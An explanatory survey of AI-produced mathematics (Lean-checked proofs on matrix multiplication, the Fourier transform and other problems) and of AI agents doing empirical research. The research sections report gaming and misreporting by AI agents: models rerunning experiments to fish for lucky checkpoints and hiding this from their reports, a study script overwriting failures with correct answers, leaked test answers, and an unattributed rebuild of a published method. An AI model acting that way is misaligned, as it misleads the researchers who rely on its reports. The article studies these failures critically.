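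The reply also works less well for programs that have to handle new inputs. Unlike a packing, a scheduling rule has to work on future jobs, and the evaluator can only test it on examples. In EvoTrace's ten contest tasks, the systems could see their scores on public tests during each run, and Pelleriti and colleagues later scored the programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests without a matching gain on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests. The sample is small, with 30 pairs of runs and problems across the four systems, so the exact percentage means little. But a rising score during the search was clearly not enough to tell which programs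 had improved.

The value of a new bound also depends on what people can learn from it. Mathematicians probably learn very little from an improvement in the third decimal place of a circle packing. But one of AlphaEvolve's constructions of Nikodym sets, which was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily, led to a better construction when the researchers simplified it by hand, and this improved on the best known result. Tao has written separate papers that build on this work and on another of AlphaEvolve's constructions. A record can also help just by showing that improvement is possible. Berthold and colleagues started with circle packing because AlphaEvolve had worked on it, and soon found a better packing with existing software.

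## Algorithms and theorems with machine-checked proofs

An evaluator can confirm that 593 balls fit around a central one by checking a single arrangement. A claim about how many steps an algorithm needs on inputs of every size requires a proof, because no number of examples can settle it. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose AI models solved famous open problems in algorithms and other areas of mathematics. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, which a computer can check.

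### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all pieces of code. A very small theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact from Lean's library. Changing the statement to `a + b = b + a + 1` causes an error because the proof no longer fits. Long proofs build on thousands of earlier facts. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives the size of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, as the main reason for using Lean.

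Whether a person or a model writes a proof, Lean turns it into a chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Mathematicians therefore have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, now distributes it with four additional kernels, since separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Some people worried that AI agents might exploit kernel bugs to avoid writing real proofs, but Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

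A Lean file can mislead people in easier ways than through a kernel bug. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build without an error. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another calls 1 a prime number. Of these six, automatic checks catch the three that add an unproved assumption, leave a gap in the proof or skip the kernel. The other three change what the words or symbols mean, and every kernel accepts them, so only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice.

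### Does the formal statement match the title?

An honest mistake in a statement can be just as misleading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, whereas the loopholes discussed earlier make a statement easier to prove.

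An expert can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of other code. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked all the important ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, carries a notice that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

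The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers aims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorem, and Xena suspects that it published some formalisations before they were finished.

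A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Lean would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way it accepts the proof of the `swap` theorem. For most of the results below, mathematicians had already shown that the problem mattered by working on it for decades.

### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly 9% led to a published result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing use as equivalent to about three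 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

If the model had answered every problem and a reviewer had accepted 5% of the wrong answers, about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong, according to the false-pass formula. Lean removes this risk for the statements it checks, but only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after the release had no Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. These three make up less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, but the true share of faulty ones could be higher because few people had read the papers closely. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that humans had apparently understood almost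 none of the proofs yet. OpenAI also warns in its own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems.

### What the exponent of matrix multiplication measures

Each entry in the product of two n×n matrices is a sum of n products. There are n² entries, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2×2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications, though it needs more additions. The method also works on large matrices, because one can cut each matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2×2 matrix, and use the same method to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by roughly seven instead of eight, so the work grows roughly as n^2.81, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

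The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any algorithm can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because an algorithm has to write down the n² entries of the product. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

| Method | Exponent | Doubling n multiplies the work by |
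|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 |
| Best method before OpenAI's | 2.371 | 5.17 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| If ω were 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last improvement to the record exponent for matrix multiplication before OpenAI's was less than 0.0002, from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (Pass, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*). OpenAI then lowered the record by about 0.12.

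### How the October proof reached 9/4

OpenAI's proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which can be done efficiently. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam explain the connection in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026). Multiplying a polynomial by a constant is the same as multiplying a row of numbers by one number, which is a very simple case of matrix multiplication. The proof turns efficient polynomial multiplication into efficient matrix multiplication, but its final steps show only that good algorithms exist, without constructing them.

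Pass supplied an explicit algorithm, and its first step shows where the saving comes from. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial A by each of four others, P₁ to P₄, and all five have two coefficients. Instead of doing four multiplications, they can multiply A by three combinations:

P₁ − zP₂,  P₂ − zP₃,  P₃ − zP₄

They then multiply the second result by z and the third by z², and add all three together. Everything that involves P₂ and P₃ cancels, which leaves

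A·P₁ − z³·A·P₄

The product A·P₁ has only three coefficients, for 1, z and z², so it doesn't overlap with the other part, which begins at z³. One can therefore read off A·P₁, use it to work out A·P₂ from the first multiplication, and continue in the same way to A·P₄.

Three multiplications have produced four products, but this saves nothing yet because each combination has three coefficients instead of two. The three combinations therefore have nine coefficients, while the original four polynomials had eight. A longer sum does give a saving, because it leaves a gap between the two remaining parts. OpenAI found a way to fit part of an additional product into this gap without making the inputs longer. In Pass's general version, c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them partial.

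Pass repeats this step with many variables, and applies it to all three dimensions of a matrix product. For a given c, the exponent can then come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 the exponent is 3, no better than the schoolbook method. With c = 10 it is 2.367, slightly below the old record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

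Other mathematicians also reworked the proof within weeks. Amanov and colleagues extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) gives a simpler argument that also works for every field. These proofs all build on OpenAI's constructions, so they aren't independent discoveries, but they show that people can understand and rebuild the argument.

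### Why nobody can do better

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether a completely different method could. Earlier lower bounds did not rule this out, since they showed only that an algorithm needs at least some fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which is compatible with an exponent of 2.

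On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can beat 9/4. The 111-page proof, which Maier summarises, begins by assuming that some algorithm does so by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm could be used to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would make the network smaller than a minimum size that OpenAI had proved separately, so the algorithm can't exist.

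The paper also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. This bound is weaker than the old one for small matrices and exceeds 2.5n² only when n is greater than 625.

The Lean version proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every field, for programs that add, subtract and multiply. It leaves out division, which the paper allows. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without raising the exponent. The Lean version also omits the bound for each particular size.

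*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), an outside check by Go Check Yourself, describes a rebuild of all 592 modules of this code, about 258,000 lines, with Mathlib as the only dependency. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof, which contained no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. The audit also clarified that the formal result doesn't depend on the companion manuscripts that the original paper cites for the minimum size of the networks, because the Lean code proves that step itself.

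Go Check Yourself then used OpenAI's theorem to prove a new result in Lean about ordinary logic circuits. The number of gates a circuit needs to test whether all the words in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. Complexity theorists had long been unable to prove bounds of this kind. The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams had pointed out that the argument about networks also applies to circuits. OpenAI had explained this step only in prose, and the new code checks it.

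Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic", the usual term for a method that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The formulas n³ for the schoolbook method and n^(9/4) for the algorithm both leave out a constant factor, and the algorithm's is enormous. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is 1,000 times as large as n^(9/4), so if the algorithm's constant factor is more than 1,000 times the schoolbook method's, the schoolbook method is still faster.

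### Multiplying large numbers

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² products of single digits. In 1234 × 5678, for example, the products in each column add up to 32, 52, 61, 60, 34, 16 and 5, from right to left, and carrying turns these sums into 7,006,652. Fast methods find the column sums with less computation by using the Fourier transform, which converts a list of numbers into another list. After converting the digits of both numbers, a computer only has to multiply matching entries, convert the result back, and carry.

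Most of the work is therefore in the transform. Since 1965, computers have used the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log₂ n steps for a list of n numbers. It works in about log₂ n rounds and combines the numbers in pairs in each round.

In October 2026, OpenAI showed that both the Fourier transform and the multiplication of whole numbers can be done in slightly fewer than n log n steps. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains the idea behind the multiplication method. The method relies on a simpler relative of the Fourier transform, the Walsh transform, which places 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and combines neighbouring numbers along one direction after another. The new method arranges the numbers so that many of the fast Fourier transform's pairwise steps happen at the same time and together form Walsh transforms.

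The method then computes a huge batch of Walsh transforms at once. It can add or subtract two half-finished transforms if both have completed the same directions. It can skip some steps by starting the transforms at different stages and mixing them partway through. With only two transforms, the extra work of making them compatible exactly cancels the saving. The method saves a little work overall only if the cubes have many dimensions and the batch is very large.

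The gain is tiny. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October version of the Fourier transform takes a number of steps proportional to n(log n)^(1−ε) for a list of n numbers, with ε = 10⁻¹³. For a list of about a million numbers, this would save about three steps in every ten trillion, even if the constant factors were the same as for an n log n algorithm. To halve the work, the logarithm of the list's length would need about three trillion digits. Cook still thought the result amazing because n log n had seemed to be the limit.

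### The November result for the Fourier transform

Seven weeks later, OpenAI improved on this tiny saving with an almost exact answer, also proved in Lean. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the result, which is about linear circuits. Each gate in a linear circuit multiplies two available values by constants and adds the results. The FFT is a linear circuit with about n log n gates. OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) gates are enough for the same transform, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of log n, and that every linear circuit for it needs at least a constant multiple of n√(log n) gates.

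The faster circuit also starts from a large batch of Walsh transforms. With suitable sign changes, a polynomial of fairly low degree gives almost every value in the result exactly. The circuit evaluates this polynomial and corrects the few remaining values separately.

For the lower bound, OpenAI showed that any smaller circuit would split the Fourier transform's matrix into two simple parts, one with few independent rows and one with few non-zero entries. The matrix can't be split this way. Earlier lower bounds of n log n all needed additional restrictions. One from 1973 applied only if no constant in the circuit was larger than 1 in absolute value, while the new bound allows any constants.

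A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof within a day. The rebuild took about four hours on an Apple M1 Max computer and showed no gaps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent of the logarithm in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check correctly failed. The Lean code doesn't cover the paper's further conclusion about multiplying polynomials.

This result has a larger theoretical saving than the October one, but it won't speed up real software either. For n = 2^20, or about a million numbers, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect implementation would be at most about 4.5 times as fast as the FFT before counting constant factors, for which the paper gives no explicit values. The theory also counts only gates, while real computers spend most of the time moving data to and from memory. Some of the constants in the circuit could also be too large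 or too sensitive to rounding errors to be usable. The result doesn't directly give a faster way to multiply whole numbers, because the theory counts each gate the same no matter how large the numbers it handles are.

According to Vitalik, most but not all of the recent algorithms found by AI seem to be galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. His list includes a machine-checked quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Some newer encryption relies on these problems, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break the current US encryption standards.

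### Is this AI-assisted coding?

The discoveries themselves came from general reasoning models, not coding agents, so they are not AI-assisted coding in the usual sense. OpenAI's October paper on matrix multiplication contains no algorithm that a programmer could implement.

Turning a proof into Lean code is programming, though, and some of these projects are very large. Anthropic's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at the code, but it used up all the memory on the blogger's computer. It compiled on a machine that Anthropic then provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project was a major piece of coding but not a mathematical discovery.

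By the standards of ordinary software, 13 million lines that need such a machine might count as poor code. This matters less for a proof, since nobody has to add features to it. But its organisation matters more if other people want to reuse parts of it, as Go Check Yourself did with OpenAI's code.

### What experts say about the ideas

Amanov and colleagues write that the matrix multiplication proof uses new ideas, and Aaronson describes its approach as completely different from the one behind the earlier records.

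Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had tried for years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean version. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz called the proof's central construction completely new and "bizarre", and thought there was a lot to learn from it. She also found that the paper's citations were often irrelevant, and that it was so badly written she couldn't read it without AI help.

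Other results rely more on known methods. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of October's 372 groups of papers, chosen because their problems were prominent. Xie rates the ideas behind the 9/4 bound and the Unique Games proof as new, but often found established methods applied in new settings. For example, one proof applies a 1983 theorem to a well-known question about an infinite group, and Xie found no earlier use of the theorem for that question. Some of the papers also rediscovered known ideas without citing them. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the major frameworks of modern mathematics. These verdicts are provisional because an AI system did the first reading and the literature searches, and some searches were incomplete.

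On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought that the two proofs' techniques looked similar. This may mean that any sufficiently strong model could have found the central idea, though it would still be new to mathematicians.

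People can also do more of the checking and explaining. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness, which settles a question that had been open for decades. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model. They verified the argument and made it simpler and clearer. The new algorithm will probably make little practical difference, because the best earlier one was already almost as fast.

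## Coding agents in empirical research

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study, submitted by an AI agent, whose script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. The script ran without an error and would have produced the same numbers if run again, but the numbers were meaningless. This case shows why experiments are harder to check than circle packings or proofs. An evaluator that confirms that no circles overlap has checked the whole claim. A program that runs an experiment only produces measurements, and the conclusion drawn from them may still be wrong because the data were unrepresentative or the comparison was unfair. A check that requires only working code and repeatable numbers therefore passes a large share of flawed studies.

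Better checks exist, but they can take a lot of time and money. In mathematics and program search, testing a candidate takes very little of either, whereas in biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A laboratory can rarely run the thousands of tests that an evolutionary search requires. Experiments on AI models fall in between. An agent can run them without human help, but each may take hours on expensive hardware, and results vary from run to run.

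### Two questions with unpublished answers

Most tests of AI research either ask agents to improve a numerical score or send their papers to anonymous reviewers. Tests based on a score leave out much of research, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question. Anonymous review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and mention only the acceptances.

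In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a central question from each of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing them for NeurIPS. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a prediction model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, as might happen if a hospital's patients gradually got older. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for computing, and full internet access.

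The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. The researchers patched a bug in the agent framework, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The agents handled the engineering better than most of the collaborators had expected. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

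The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on changing data, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work and did not change course in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. The agent had also relied mostly on artificial changes to the data.

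In the project on personas, the agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It stopped after five hours because the first method had given some basic positive results. Much later, it tested a rival method with the same amount of training, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

The graders gave the papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, the highest or joint highest mark each received. They also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents did worse at designing a fair test of an idea and at finding a better idea when the first had failed.

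Each agent could send its draft to another AI system for review. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, it pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that nothing would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

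That record doesn't show that the AI reviewer could recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent framework. This agent did better by using real data that had changed over time, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, this time in the opposite way, spending nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days.

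Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers who led the project acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Their instructions required a paper even if the agent had found nothing worth publishing. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the experiment compares the agents with a professional standard rather than with what a person could have done in that time. But the graders objected mostly to poor choices of data and faulty reasoning, which more time would not necessarily fix.

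Newer models may do better. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The average covers very different tasks, including graphic design, so it is only weak evidence about research.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of research ability in which agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

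On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the part of the gain that fell within the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept good scores that were due to chance. Suppose a method is useless and its scores vary randomly around the old average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, so someone who sees only that run will think the method works. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints",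 meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both models also barely acknowledged the existing work behind their methods.

The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues behaved quite differently from Epoch AI's. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments to support a better story. Lower-level agents did invent or misrepresent results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The difference may have arisen because Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, which gave them something to exploit. But the models and instructions also differed, so the two experiments can't show whether that was the cause.

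Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO, but didn't mention where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

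The standard was high, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. Comparing the agents with typical researchers would require giving a group of people the same task and computing budget. Fable 5's result could also be unusually low because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

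### Experiments in which agents beat people

Agents have done much better on some other research tasks with a fixed measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

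The agents found methods that worked better than the experts' proposals, which is a success at a central part of empirical research. But as the title indicates, people already understood the faults well enough to measure them. A method may also lower a model's deception score by teaching it to avoid only the kinds of deception tested. And the result concerns the agents' best methods, so it doesn't show how good their typical ones were.

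Kirgis and colleagues list other tasks with a fixed measure of success on which agents have beaten expert humans, such as training a small language model as efficiently as possible. Agents can beat people at such a task without a new idea. In an experiment on a training benchmark, the AI company Prime Intellect gave agents no internet access, partly because earlier agents had seemed too focused on existing solutions. Still, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning entries all resembled published ones.

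Agents may speed up research a great deal even if they can't yet do all of it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of this acceleration. The estimate is compatible with the failed projects, because a company's researchers can choose the questions themselves and leave the engineering to agents. It covers the combined work of people and AI, so it doesn't show how much the agents could have done alone.

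### A society of 936 AI-run studies

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger experiment, which Maier describes in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, each with its code and data. People supplied the computers, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

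In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own findings before publishing, making 32 corrections in all. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

The numbers in the papers also matched the experiments' output. The agents kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. When agents recalculated main findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But this check would not have detected the script that overwrote failed attempts, because the false results would have been in the output files.

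An agent found that script by reading the code. It was the editor of a journal that one laboratory had set up for agents to run, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When the credit ran out and the reviewers stopped working, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes had found a serious flaw in each. The flaws were the script, a checking program that looked up the answers, and a prompt that gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

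Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were almost useless for judging whether a paper still had the flaw. The corrected papers disclosed their limitations, but the reviewers couldn't distinguish these from limitations an author had missed.

The reviewers' criticism became more useful when a guest editor tested it by turning 276 of their objections into programs and running them on the studies' data. Of the 156 objections that the reviewers had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The reviewers judged which objections mattered better than chance, but they were often wrong.

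The agents were weakest at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a service's rate limit and presented the plot as a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself.

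### How new were the studies?

In the first of the preprint's two comparisons with human research, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, with the authorship hidden. The agent studies scored about two points higher for rigour and for how well their claims matched the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 points lower for significance.

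The agents' overall advantage over humans came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for repeating experiments. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) was too general in reporting that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. The ratings are also weak evidence. The Gemini models read only the text, and all 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges that the researchers tested failed a simple check using text with scrambled words. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), a survey of 6,749 scientists, likewise found that AI judges agreed only weakly with experts about the quality of research ideas.

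In the second comparison, the researchers compared the content of 125 of the agents' studies with that of 166 papers from major conferences. The agents' studies were on continual learning, their most common subject, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| Share of papers | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
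| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves, and stopped there. This gap is far larger than the one in the ratings, but the comparison is not quite fair. Conferences had accepted all the human papers, and they tend to select papers with a new method that beats the old ones. The agents' studies had not been selected this way, and the agents got as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one. Including rejected human papers would probably narrow the gap.

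The agents also didn't build on each other's work more than chance would predict, judging by the length of citation chains. In separate trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of trying different ones.

Giving agents more freedom to choose the question hasn't solved this problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent formed its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be good or borderline for a small workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. There were no human decisions to calibrate these reviews against. In trial runs, the one or two sentences that set the research area changed what kind of research the agent produced, so people still influenced the choice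 of question.

### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system that occurs next to a series of repeated DNA sequences. CRISPR, now the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology, also first attracted attention as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA.

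The search took 950 agents 21 hours. The claimed discovery was the repeating pattern around an already known enzyme, not a new DNA sequence, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent spotted the repeats by eye.

Some biologists objected that this was not much of a discovery. One argued, in a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what this system does. CRISPR also began as an unexplained repeat, but it became important only because of what people later learned about it, and most unexplained patterns may lead nowhere.

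Another objection was that the pattern was not new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

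Whether Mestre's team had the pattern first and whether his conversations with Claude influenced its result are separate disputes. If the team had it first, the pattern was already known, and Claude's finding is not a discovery in the sense used here, even if Claude never had access to the conversations. It could still be an independent rediscovery, which would be good evidence of ability, but it would be evidence of very little if the conversations influenced it. Outsiders can't check whether they did without Anthropic's records. The dispute also exposes a weakness in tests that rely on unpublished answers, because a finding that is absent from the internet may still have appeared in a researcher's conversations with a model.

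### Protein designs

OpenAI's November 2026 test of protein design had a much clearer measure of success. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins that would bind to five chosen targets. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

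A success rate of 11% can be very useful when a laboratory can test every design. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. In practice, the rate probably differs between targets, and similar designs may fail for the same reason, so the real chance could be lower. A low success rate does little harm here, as in the searches with an exact check described earlier, but each laboratory test takes time and money.

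Specialised biology models helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the 11% is the combined result of GPT-6.2 and those models. A protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a medicine.

### Reproducing research and finding software flaws

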